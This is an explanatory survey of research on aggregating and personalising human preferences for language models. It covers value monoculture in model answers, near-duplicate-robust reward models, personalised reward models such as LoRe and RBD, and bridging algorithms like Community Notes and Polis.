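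Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models leave out common values in this way, using two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and accept social change. The other runs from survival values, which prioritise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which prioritise individual autonomy.

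The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the same five countries, with each sample matched to the national population. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for writing ideas or for help talking to one's mother, and chose between four answers. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. For most prompts, the researchers had selected the other three to represent the two ends of one of the dimensions and a balanced position between them. They scored each choice as 0 for traditional or survival, 0.5 for balanced, and 1 for secular-rational or self-expression, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension.

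People's scores varied widely within each of the five countries but followed a similar pattern across them, so nationality was a poor guide to which values people preferred in these answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the prompts were about everyday matters, unlike the World Values Survey's questions about God, abortion and national pride.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and used GPT-4o to judge which values the answers expressed. In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular-rational and self-expression sides of the two dimensions. Zhang and colleagues call this an **algorithmic monoculture**, meaning that many different models produce much the same results. The models leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

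The English answers matched the preference scores of only 41% of people. Zhang and colleagues counted a person as matched if they scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions.

The figure leaves out every case in which someone chose the default Llama answer, so it does not mean that the other 59% dislike what chatbots write. People chose that answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues excluded those cases because the default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave people two options of that kind. When they included these choices, people's scores moved towards self-expression, although many people in every country still leaned towards survival values.

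Chance probably also made people look more varied than they are. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, or seven per dimension if split evenly. After the default choices are removed, a typical American's score on one dimension would depend on about three choices. Each model's score was an average over all the relevant prompts, so it would vary much less by chance.

The models' lack of variety is also apparent without this comparison. Annotators usually see at most four answers to a prompt, so Zhang and colleagues checked how often a set of four contained at least one answer expressing each value. On average, only 15% of sets included a traditional answer and 30% a survival-oriented one. They also say that 60–80% of sets lacked such an answer, but these averages imply 85% and 70%. Making the models' word choice more random did not reliably help, since the wording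 of an answer can change while the values it expresses stay the same.

The models tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from early 2025, so newer models may behave differently. But researchers still rely on preference datasets built from older models' answers.

### Why training could not supply the missing values

Zhang and colleagues next asked whether training could teach a model values that rarely appeared in the answers. They took prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o act as the annotator, always choosing the answer that best expressed one target value. This made the training task unusually easy, because a real annotator also cares about accuracy, length and tone.

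They tried four methods on two Llama models, and each has trouble when the available answers are alike:

- **Prompt steering** shows the model ten examples of preferred answers. If the most traditional answer available is barely traditional, the examples look like ordinary answers.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to imitate the preferred answers, so it learns to write more of what it already wrote.
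- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** learns from the difference between preferred and rejected answers. If they express the same values, the difference is mostly wording.
- **Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)**, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several answers and rewards those that score better than the rest. It can't reward a traditional answer that the model never writes.

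GPT-4o then judged how often the trained model's answer expressed the target value better than the original model's, so 50% means no improvement. These are the results for DPO on the smaller Llama model:

| Target value | Ordinary answers from one model | Ordinary answers from 21 models | Deliberately varied answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
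| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

The middle column uses PRISM's original answers. Although these came from 21 models, the three methods that retrain the model succeeded only 50–65% of the time across all the target values. Zhang and colleagues call this a failure to learn, which is a little too strong for survival values, where the rate was 60% or more. But collecting answers from more models clearly helped much less than varying the answers on purpose.

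The varied answers came from **negatively correlated sampling**, which makes an answer less likely to appear if a similar one is already in the set. Zhang and colleagues did this by asking one model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values". The model can then take account of the answers it has already written, which it can't do when it writes each one separately.

For example, when given the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o began all four of its ordinary answers with "Of course!" and asked what the user wanted to talk about. When it wrote a varied set, it offered in one answer to talk through the task, suggested in another spending just five minutes on it, and said in a third that life isn't all about productivity.

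Averaged over the models, this request raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%. Because the request named neither value, the increases suggest that the models could already express both but rarely did so by default. With the varied answers, the three retraining methods succeeded 55–96% of the time. Prompt steering improved less, and it left the smaller model worse than before, at 43%, when the target was survival values.

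Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this remedy is weaker than their evidence for the problem. They showed that ordinary sampling misses two well-known dimensions of values, but they did not measure whether the new method helps with others. The method also depends on what a language model treats as diverse. Even with it, 40% of the varied sets had no traditional answer.

The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, in which the first set of answers in each conversation contains three varied answers and one default. Annotators wrote some of the prompts and could raise politics or religion. But when the researchers had a model write the shared prompts, they excluded politics, mental health and human rights. The shared prompts are the most useful for measuring disagreement because many people judged them, but they leave out some of the subjects on which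 people disagree most.

Varying the answers can also change which one wins, because Borda scores depend on how often each alternative appears.

### Near-duplicate answers

The same dependence causes trouble when a model writes several versions of one answer. In the example of the sick mother, the advice to keep the job had a Borda score of 0.60 and the list of local care services had 0.55. Suppose the model had written three versions of the advice to move home, rather than one, and people felt the same about all three.

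Keeping the job still scores 0.60, because it beats every other answer by 60% to 40%. The list loses to keeping the job by the same margin but beats each version of moving home by 70% to 30%, counting Eva's tie as half a win. The list's score is now (0.4 + 3 × 0.7)/4, or 0.625, so it moves into first place even though no rater's preferences have changed.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that copying one answer can change how standard reward models rank the others. In their example, copying the least popular of three answers changes which of the other two wins. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to find, and language models produce many of them.

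Their solution is to weight each answer by how different it is from the others. They represent answers as points in a space, with similar answers close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other answer in the sample. When fitting the reward model, they multiply each comparison's importance by the weights of both answers.

On a square map with answers at three of the corners, the answer at the corner between the other two has a weight of 0.25, and the other two have 0.375 each. If someone adds a near-duplicate right beside one of the 0.375 answers, the original's weight falls to 0.025 and the near-duplicate gets 0.395. Together they have 0.42, only slightly more than the original had alone. The other 0.375 answer falls to 0.34, and the middle answer falls to 0.24.

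In the example of the sick mother, the three versions of moving home would ideally share the weight of one answer. The list's score would then return to 0.55, and keeping the job would win again. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, with their weights, adding an answer close enough to an existing one barely changes the scores. The proof assumes that people have similar opinions of similar answers.

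Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini, which also simulated three types of annotator who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. A standard reward model scored descriptions of romance highest on average, but favoured art after the researchers added near-duplicates to the data. The weighted model's scores hardly changed. The experiment shows that the problem can occur with realistic text, but not how common it is, since the researchers designed the dataset to contain duplicates and used no human annotators.

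The weights could also give too much influence to strange answers. An incoherent answer might receive a large weight because it is far from all the others, even though that distance comes from poor quality and not from a distinct point of view.

Deciding which answers are close is a harder problem. As Halpern and colleagues point out, the guarantee holds only for the measure of distance developers choose. "Keep the job" and "keep the job and pay a carer" look similar as text, and the four people who rated both gave them identical ratings. But Eva has rated only the first, and she might like the second much more because her mother would have help. Treating the two as near-duplicates assumes she feels the same about both, which is a similarity assumption about answers rather than about people.

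## Personalised reward models that pool similar people

Developers could fit a separate reward model to each person, but most people make too few comparisons for that. Personalised reward models, in which some parameters differ from person to person, use an approach from collaborative filtering. They give each person their own scores but build those scores from parts that everyone shares.

### A personal mixture of shared rewards

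Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, applied matrix factorisation to reward models. Their method, low-rank reward modelling (LoRe), learns K shared reward functions, each of which can score any answer to any prompt. Each person u has K weights, and their reward for answer y to prompt x is

$$r_u(x,y) = w_{u1}R_1(x,y) + w_{u2}R_2(x,y) + \dots + w_{uK}R_K(x,y)$$

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so each person's reward is a weighted average of the shared ones.

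Because a chatbot can always write new answers, LoRe calculates the shared scores from the text. In the main experiments, an existing reward model turned each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. Each shared function was a weighted sum of those numbers. With eight shared functions, LoRe learns 32,768 weights from everybody's data and only eight for each person.

Training fits the shared functions and everyone's weights together, using the Bradley–Terry formula. For a new person, the program keeps the shared functions fixed and fits only that person's weights.

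Suppose two shared functions score the four answers about the sick mother as Ana and Dora did. A newcomer, Finn, prefers moving home (B) to keeping the job (A), and prefers the list of local care services (C) to moving home. If w is his weight on Ana's function, his score is 1 + 4w for A, 5 − 4w for B and 4 for C. His first choice suggests that w is below 0.5 and his second that it is above 0.25, and the best fit is about 0.33. Finn has never seen answer D, which advises keeping the job and paying a carer, but both functions score it the same as A, so the model predicts an 84% chance that he would prefer the list to D.

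Bose and colleagues used PRISM to learn the shared functions from 643 people, then fitted weights for 643 others from an average of fewer than four comparisons each. They reported that LoRe predicted 71.0% of held-out choices, compared with 62.5% for a single reward model, but those figures turned out to be unreliable.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found a bug in the LoRe code when they reused it. The code passed on each preferred answer as ordinary text but each rejected answer as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the rejected answer from its punctuation. In their rerun, correcting the format cut LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model that supplied the embeddings. They say that correspondence with Bose and colleagues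 indicates that the bug affected the published figures, though it isn't clear why those figures were nearer 71% than 98%.

A second rerun also found no advantage for LoRe on PRISM. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reports 60.0% for LoRe and 60.1% for a single reward model. LoRe was slightly better at predicting which summaries of Reddit posts people preferred, by 61.3% to 59.5%, when each person in the training data supplied 100 comparisons.

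### Prototypes, latent vectors and groups

Other methods make different assumptions about what people share. PAL, one of the methods Bose and colleagues used for comparison, gives each person an ideal point and scores an answer by how close it comes to that point. Each ideal point is a mixture of a few prototypes that the system learns from everyone. A cluster model is stricter because it gives each person the reward of a single cluster.

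In variational preference learning (VPL), a neural network compresses a person's comparisons into a latent vector, a list of numbers that the reward model takes as an extra input. VPL can represent more complicated tastes than a weighted average can, but it scored only 59.2% on PRISM in the tests by Lee and colleagues. Their own method estimates a range for each person instead of a single point, so it can treat somebody with three comparisons more cautiously than somebody with 19.

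Some systems personalise by group. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) described Reddit comments by 19 attributes, such as humour, politeness and tradition, and learned how much different communities cared about each. For example, a history forum favoured long answers, and a forum for stories about malicious compliance favoured sarcasm. Because the model learned from comments' net votes, it describes each community's prevailing taste and can't represent a member of the second forum who dislikes sarcasm.

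Pooling doesn't always improve much on modelling each person separately. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods in *When Personalization Meets Reality* and found that a separate reward model for each person performed strongly, with the best pooled methods improving on it by up to 6%. However, their three datasets had only five to eight users, with thousands of comparisons each, and two of the three used simulated preferences. Personalisation also lowered scores on general tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%, so a model that better predicts one person's preferences can be a worse guide to what is safe.

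### What non-negative weights rule out

With only one shared function, LoRe's rules set everyone's weight to exactly 1. If that function rewards humour, the model treats everyone as liking humour, and it cannot represent one person disliking what another likes.

Adding functions helps, but some people may still not fit the model. In Finn's example, keeping the job scores higher than the list of care services only if w is above 0.75, and moving home scores higher than the list only if w is below 0.25. Both can't be true at once, so the model can't represent someone who finds the list useless and wants definite advice either way. Allowing negative weights solves this. With a weight of −1 on each function, both kinds of definite advice score −6 and the list scores −8.

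Eldagla and colleagues tested the restriction on simulated people with opposing tastes. With one shared function, LoRe predicted 51% of choices, about the same as guessing, while a version that allowed negative weights predicted 89%. LoRe also reached 89% with two functions, because one could reward what the other penalised. Under the restriction, a model may therefore need two functions to represent a disagreement that it could otherwise represent with one.

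### Switching off the personal part

Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), the method that Eldagla and colleagues developed, allows negative weights and splits each person's weights in two:

$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$$

The population term, w̄, is the same for everyone, and δ is person u's difference from it. After fitting the model, the researchers could set every δ to zero and see how the predictions changed.

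The test covered 200 Community Alignment annotators who had rated answers in English, with a median of 225 comparisons each. The pretrained reward model predicted 64% of held-out choices and RBD about 67%. Switching off the personal terms changed RBD's accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. All the improvement came from the shared direction, the weighting of the embedding that everyone had in common. LoRe predicted about 61% of held-out choices but 99.5% of the choices it trained on, so it had mostly memorised its training data.

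RBD penalises large personal terms to stop them from fitting noise, which could have hidden real differences between people. But removing the penalty didn't change the result, and the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons showed no gain either. For 60 new people, adapting to the individual was slightly worse than using the shared direction alone, scoring 65.4% after five comparisons and 66.1% after 50, against 66.6% for the shared direction. On PRISM, a person's own direction predicted their choices no better than a random stranger's.

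A method that finds no personal differences might be unable to detect them, so Eldagla and colleagues also built cases where they knew people differed. They simulated 60 people who often disagreed about the same pair of answers. They also planted a preference in the real PRISM embeddings so that two groups wanted opposite things, with 15 comparisons per person.

| Data | One direction for everyone | Each person's own direction |
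|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | about 67% | about 67% |
| Simulated people | 52% | 91% |
| PRISM with a planted preference | 57% | 88% |

RBD can therefore find strong personal differences when they exist, but it was less good at telling individuals apart. Even among simulated people, it matched only about half to their own direction.

### Why the personal terms added nothing

A shortage of data probably isn't the main reason. Fifteen comparisons per person were enough to recover the planted preference, while hundreds of real comparisons produced no gain. But the planted preference was strong and divided people into only two groups, and weaker or more varied differences would take more data to find.

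The answers may have been too alike to reveal differences in values. Dong and colleagues also point out that people choose less consistently when answers barely differ, which limits how well any model can predict their choices. This explanation fits PRISM better than Community Alignment, whose designers varied the first set of answers in each conversation. But Eldagla and colleagues did not report results for those sets separately.

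The embeddings may also have left out what people disagreed about. They came from a reward model that gives one score for everybody, so its training did little to encourage preserving information that matters only to a minority. The planted preference can't rule this out, because the researchers added it to the embeddings directly.

Lee and colleagues retrained the embedding model along with the rewards. Their method reached 61.8% accuracy on PRISM, 1.7 points above a single reward model, but it isn't clear that personal tastes explain this gain. When they removed the part of the training that discounts uncertain estimates, accuracy fell to 58.2%, below the single model.

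Or people may agree about chatbot answers more than the discussion of conflicting values suggests. Eldagla and colleagues fitted a shared direction to half of the annotators, and it predicted 67.0% of the other half's choices. A direction fitted to that other half predicted 67.2%. Both directions still got about a third of the choices wrong. Some of those errors must come from careless or arbitrary choices, but others could reflect tastes that depend on the subject. RBD uses the same direction for a person across all subjects, unlike GroupLens, which kept a separate table for each newsgroup.

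The experiments can't distinguish between these last three explanations. They do show that, in these two datasets, a person's past choices revealed no general taste that was better than the average across people at predicting their preferences. A developer who claims to have personalised a reward model should at least repeat the test with the personal part switched off.

### Demographic labels and value profiles

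Similar people are much more informative when the data are direct questions about values. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, used answers from 93,279 people to the World Values Survey. For 800 people, they used 200 of each person's answers to predict others:

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 36.6% |
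| GPT-4o, given 200 of the person's answers | 49.5% |
| GPT-4o, given only demographics | 50.5% |
| The most common answer worldwide | 56.8% |
| The answer of the most similar respondent | 61.7% |
| The most common answer among the most similar respondents | 66.6% |

This is good evidence for the neighbour assumption, that people who agreed before will agree again. It also shows that pooling several neighbours works better than copying one. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did worse than giving everyone the world's most common answer, although neighbour methods could extract far more information from the same 200 answers.

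GPT-4o's score is therefore a poor measure of how much demographics reveal. Jiang and colleagues ran a fairer test by training a smaller model either on demographics or on people's answers to other questions. On a simpler version of the questions, which merged similar options, the model was 67.4% accurate with demographics and 73.5% accurate with people's other answers. Always guessing the most common answer worldwide was 65.0% accurate, so demographics added 2.4 percentage points and people's other answers added 8.5.

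In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a person's past ratings and write a value profile, a short description of the values that might explain those ratings. A second model used the profile to predict the person's other ratings. On the four largest datasets, profiles preserved more than 70% of the useful information in the original ratings. Demographics generally added little, except in a survey of American political opinions, where party affiliation was highly predictive and demographics did better than profiles.

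People can read and dispute their own value profiles, unlike latent vectors. When raters were sorted into eight clusters by profile, the clusters predicted their political opinions and toxicity judgments about as well as individual profiles did. Clusters worked less well for hate speech and moral judgments, so a few shared types may describe people well enough on one subject and poorly on another.

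*ExpertIVS* (2026) built descriptions of individuals from their survey answers and found that demographics added little once a model had such a description. Models were also poor at guessing people's demographics from their values, with accuracy ranging from 39.5% in Kenya to 59.2% in the UK.

Demographic labels can also make predictions more accurate on average while hiding individual differences. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to answer 55 World Values Survey questions as 1,000 real respondents would. Adding details such as age, education and occupation improved the fit for five models. For GPT-5.1, the average correlation with people's real answers rose from 0.584 to 0.613. But for 81% of people, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to their demographic group's typical answers than the person's own answers were. Another group member's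 answers were closer than the person's own about half the time.

Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, but some of it is unavoidable. The best guess about someone known only by a few labels is close to the typical answer among people with those labels, so the result is stronger evidence that labels contain little information about individuals than that models misuse them. This reasoning doesn't apply to Qwen2.5-7B, which gave 69% of people answers closer to the group's typical ones even though the labels made it less accurate.

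Replacing the labels with a simulated conversation about careers or investments cut GPT-5.1's figure from 81% to 32%. The model's answers moved away from the group's typical answers but did not get closer to the individual's. They fitted people less well (a correlation of 0.539) than when the model had no information (0.574).

Labels are still useful for checking whether a system serves some groups worse than others. Wu and Bodhwani recommend them for defining and auditing a population, and warn against assuming that a group has one standard viewpoint. Narrower groups don't necessarily solve the problem, because each one has fewer respondents.

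### When personalisation confirms existing views

One objection to personalisation is that even a reward model that worked perfectly could create echo chambers. If Ana approves of answers that defend staying at work and Dora approves of answers that praise moving home, training would teach the chatbot to give each of them the argument she already accepts. Politics is an obvious area of concern, and it is also where Sorensen and colleagues found that demographics predicted people best.

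Language models already adapt to users' politics without personalised rewards. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) replaced a politically contested term with an alternative while keeping the question the same. The swap reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of paired questions for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. Telling a model the user's ideology also moved its answers towards the user's position. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) gave seven models invented personas to adopt and found larger political shifts in larger models.

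People could also sort themselves into groups by choosing different chatbots. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money. If each company trains on its own users' feedback, the models could diverge and each attract a more partisan audience.

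To test the middle step, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of initially identical models on simulated feedback. One model's audience was 90% Democrats and the other's 90% Republicans, a stronger split than they expect in the real market. On 160 new questions that divide the two parties, the paired models gave different answers 12%, 21% or 41% of the time, depending on the type of model. Some of these differences could be random, because the researchers did not train pairs on identical feedback for comparison. But in every run, the average difference was in the expected political direction.

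In a smaller model, which the researchers trained only once under each condition, the divergence fell from 32% when the two versions learned from separate audiences to 4% when both learned from the whole population. But pooling everyone's feedback produces a single reward for everyone, which brings back the aggregation problems that personalisation was supposed to avoid.

A single model can also answer users differently by party, so a company could give partisan answers without building partisan models. When Törnberg and colleagues included each user's party in the training data, one model gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19–24% of questions, while another did so for only 3–4%.

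These experiments measured what models wrote, not how it affected readers. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites earlier research in which search systems based on language models led to more selective reading and more polarised opinions. That is closer to the harm described in the objection, but it concerns search, not personalised rewards. If the personal part of a reward model adds as little as it did in RBD, personalised reward models are for now a smaller risk than chatbots that respond to political cues in the conversation.

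Low-rank methods make it difficult for developers to personalise only tone and length while keeping the substance the same for everyone, because the shared functions have no labels. Eldagla and colleagues show that, in RBD, many different sets of shared functions produce exactly the same predictions. No single function has to correspond to tone or to politics, so a developer can't simply switch off the one for politics.

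### A jury of personal reward models

Personal reward models can also help choose one answer for everybody. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026), a chatbot writes several candidate answers, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Developers can see how each juror voted and change the rule, whereas a single reward model combines people's preferences implicitly.

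Freedman mainly used instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer that the fewest jurors rank first. Unlike the Borda count, this rule gives the same result when a model adds a near-duplicate of an existing answer, as long as the jurors rank the two together. Minorities can still lose the vote, but people can inspect and debate the rule.

The system also allows for values that change over time. Developers ask new participants some of the original questions, keep the shared functions fixed and fit only the new participants' weights. Freedman demonstrated this with simulated people from different centuries. In the 16th-century group, 75% belonged to a type that gave equality an average weight of −1.0, while 70% of the 21st-century group belonged to a type that gave it +1.2. Both the make-up of the jury and the voting rule could substantially change which answer won.

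The simulated jurors disagreed because Freedman designed them to. Results from RBD, which Freedman also worked on, suggest that a jury fitted to real comparisons might be much less varied. On Community Alignment, people's individual directions were all close to the shared one, so jurors built from them would tend to vote alike and the choice of voting rule would hardly matter. Because the shared functions stay fixed, they may also be unable to represent later participants' disagreement about a moral question if the original participants never compared answers that differed on it.

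## How bridging algorithms find agreement across divides

When one answer has to serve everybody, an ordinary vote favours the larger group. Bridging algorithms instead reward content when people who usually disagree approve of it. In the example of the sick mother, Ana, Ben and Cem favour keeping the job, while Dora and Eva favour moving home. A vote would choose keeping the job, but a bridging algorithm would choose the list of local care services, which all five rated 4 out of 5.

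The best-known bridging system is Community Notes, on the social network X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. X says it shows a note publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. The algorithm starts with no information about contributors' points of view, so it infers from their past ratings who differs from whom.

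### The Community Notes formula

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the algorithm, which they developed at Twitter under the project's original name. It uses matrix factorisation, as many recommenders do, and predicts how rater u will rate note n:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

A rating of 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful". The terms are:

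- μ, the baseline, reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- i_u is the rater's leniency.
- i_n, the note term, is how helpful raters find the note after allowing for their leniency and viewpoints.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on the polarity axis, a line that the algorithm learns from how raters disagree. Their product raises the prediction if the rater and note are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides.

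A recommender would use the whole prediction to decide what to show each person, but Community Notes uses i_n to decide whether to show the note to everyone.

An idealised example shows the difference. Suppose μ is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient (so i_u is 0), and there are two camps, at +1 and −1 on the polarity axis. Raters from one camp all give a partisan note 1 and raters from the other all give it 0, but 80% of its raters come from the camp that gives it 1. A second note, with broad appeal, averages 0.8 in both camps.

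| | Camp at +1 | Camp at −1 | Average of all ratings | Note term (i_n) | Note position (f_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Broad note | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |

The partisan note's ratings require 0.5 + i_n + f_n = 1 for one camp and 0.5 + i_n − f_n = 0 for the other. The only solution is i_n = 0 and f_n = 0.5, so the note's position explains all of its support. A recommender would still show this note to the camp at +1, because its predicted rating there is 1, compared with 0.8 for the broad note.

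In this example, the note term is the average of the two camps' ratings minus 0.5, however many raters each camp supplies. Until 28 February 2022, according to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, X instead published a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". A camp could therefore publish its own partisan note by supplying 84% of the raters, whereas under the new formula the note term would stay at 0 even if the camp supplied 99%.

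### Why the note term has a larger penalty

Real ratings are much sparser than this. In the early data, the median note had only four ratings, which could easily all come from one side.

Suppose only people at +1 have rated a note, and all of them found it helpful. The formula then requires i_n + f_n to be 0.5, but the ratings don't show how to divide that between broad appeal and appeal to one camp. The algorithm settles this with penalties. It chooses the terms that minimise

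$$\sum \left[(r_{un} - \hat{r}_{un})^2 + 0.15\,(i_u^2 + i_n^2 + \mu^2) + 0.03\,(f_u^2 + f_n^2)\right]$$

In the idealised example, the baseline and the raters' positions are fixed, and each note is penalised once. The penalty on i_n is five times as heavy as the penalty on f_n, so the solution with the lowest total penalty makes f_n five times as large as i_n. The note therefore gets an i_n of about 0.08 and an f_n of about 0.42. If the penalties were equal, both would be about 0.25.

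Now suppose that an equal number of people at −1 also rate the note helpful. A large f_n no longer fits, because it would predict low ratings from them. The algorithm has to explain the support with i_n, which rises to nearly 0.5. The heavier penalty thus makes the algorithm treat support as partisan until people on the other side also rate the note helpful. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty because they thought showing a bad note would do more harm than missing a good one.

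They published notes with an i_n of at least 0.40 and labelled those at −0.08 or below "not helpful". Notes in between needed more ratings. Even the broad note in the table would not be published, because its note term is only 0.3. To reach 0.40, the two camps' ratings would have to average 0.9, so even if one camp were unanimous, at least 80% of the other would have to support the note. These percentages apply only to the idealised example, since real raters are spread along the axis and the real baseline need not be 0.5.

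After a first round of scoring, the 2022 algorithm also dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many poor notes. These filters removed roughly half the raters and half the ratings before the final round. They offer some protection against careless or malicious raters, but they can also exclude people who sincerely and persistently disagree with the notes that bridging favours. The final agreement is then partly among people whose ratings already tended to match the algorithm's provisional verdicts.

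Surveys suggest that the polarity axis captured at least some of the divide between America's political parties, even though the algorithm had no data on party. Wojcik and colleagues showed notes to Twitter users who were not contributors. Democrats found the algorithm's choices about 3 percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful. The selected notes still appealed more to Democrats, nearly 80% of whom found them helpful in a later survey, compared with only about half of Republicans.

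Other platforms have since adopted the method. Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) says the company initially based its version on X's open-source algorithm.

### From notes to public consultation

Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, use "bridging" to describe outcomes that people endorse despite otherwise holding opposing views. They trace the idea to a 2022 report by Aviv Ovadya. Under a broader definition, a system is bridging to the extent that it increases mutual understanding and trust across divides, even if people still disagree. This makes room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation.

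Approval from both sides is only a proxy for bridging in this broader sense. A puppy video might please everyone without helping them understand each other. People on the left and right might also share a prejudice against a small minority, and an algorithm that measured only the left–right divide would reward content that expressed that prejudice.

Polis, a platform for public consultations, measures agreement across divides in a different way. Participants write short statements about an issue and vote on each other's. Polis has informed policy on ridesharing in Taiwan. According to Blair and colleagues, its software fills each missing vote with the average vote on that statement, then reduces everyone's votes to a position on a two-dimensional map. It divides the people on the map into between two and five groups and scores each statement by

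$$\text{consensus} = \prod_g \frac{A_g + 1}{R_g + 2}$$

Here A_g is the number of people in group g who agree with the statement, and R_g is the number who voted on it. The symbol ∏ means that the software multiplies the groups' results together. Adding 1 to A_g and 2 to R_g gives a group with no votes a neutral value of one half. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that even a small group can stop a statement from scoring highly if its members all oppose it.

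If the two notes from the earlier example were Polis statements, with 80 voters in one group and 20 in the other, the partisan note would score about 0.04 and the broad one about 0.61.

Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya, typically starts with groups that its users have chosen in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians. It scores each statement by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. This table compares the three approaches, ignoring penalties and the small adjustments in the Polis formula:

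| Support in the two groups | Community Notes term | Polis score | Remesh score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% and 75% | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 100% and 60% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 80% and 80% | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Community Notes, Polis and Remesh all reject a statement that only one group likes, but they treat uneven support differently. In the idealised version of Community Notes, extra enthusiasm in one camp can fully make up for less in the other. In Polis it can only partly do so, and in Remesh it can't do so at all.

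The Polis score can also favour a small group more than its stated purpose suggests. Blair and colleagues give an example with groups of 70 and 30 people, in which 60 people support a statement. If 60% of each group support it, the score is 0.36. If all 30 people in the smaller group support it but only 30 of the 70 in the larger group do, the score rises to 0.43, even though most of the larger group doesn't support it. The score multiplies the groups' approval rates, so for a fixed number of supporters it favours equal numbers from each group rather than equal rates.

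One worry is that statements might win support from both sides by being vague enough for each side to read them in its own way. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tested this in four Polis datasets, scoring each statement by its support in the less favourable of two groups. Ambiguous statements did not score significantly higher in any of them. This is evidence against the worry, although a clear statement can still be bland.

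### Who counts as different

Bridging depends on a version of the similarity assumption. To reward agreement between people who differ, a developer must first decide which people are similar. The algorithm then treats approval from some people on each side as evidence of what others on that side would approve. If it places Dora and Eva close together, Dora's approval of a note can be evidence that the note appeals to people like Eva, even if Eva has never seen it.

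The basic Community Notes model gives each rater one position that applies to every subject. But as in a recommender, people who agree about one subject may disagree about another.

The three systems also define difference in their own ways. Community Notes measures how far apart people's past ratings place them on the polarity axis. Polis counts people as different if its software has put them in separate groups, so two people just either side of a boundary count as different, while two people at opposite ends of the same group do not. Remesh can divide people by nationality or another label. None of these systems requires data on who is friends with whom, so none relies on homophily.

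These choices affect whether a minority can block a statement. A small group that Polis identifies as separate can lower the score of anything it opposes. On the polarity axis, a small group that disagrees with both camps for its own reasons may end up near the middle. Its objections would then count only as a few more low ratings, which could have little effect on i_n if both camps supplied many more high ones.

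Blair and colleagues found that dividing people into groups only once can produce strange results. They applied the Polis method to data from 2,836 voters in the 2007 French presidential election, who had marked every candidate they approved of. Of these voters, 47% approved of the centrist François Bayrou, including people with varied views about the other candidates. But the Polis method ranked him 11th out of 12. The candidate it ranked first had less support, and those supporters were more alike.

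The groups are also unreliable when many votes are missing. In typical public Polis data, the average person has voted on only about 15% of the statements. Blair and colleagues hid some of the French votes, imitating the way Polis chooses which statements to show people. When few votes remained, the new Polis rankings tended to run in the opposite direction to those based on the full data.

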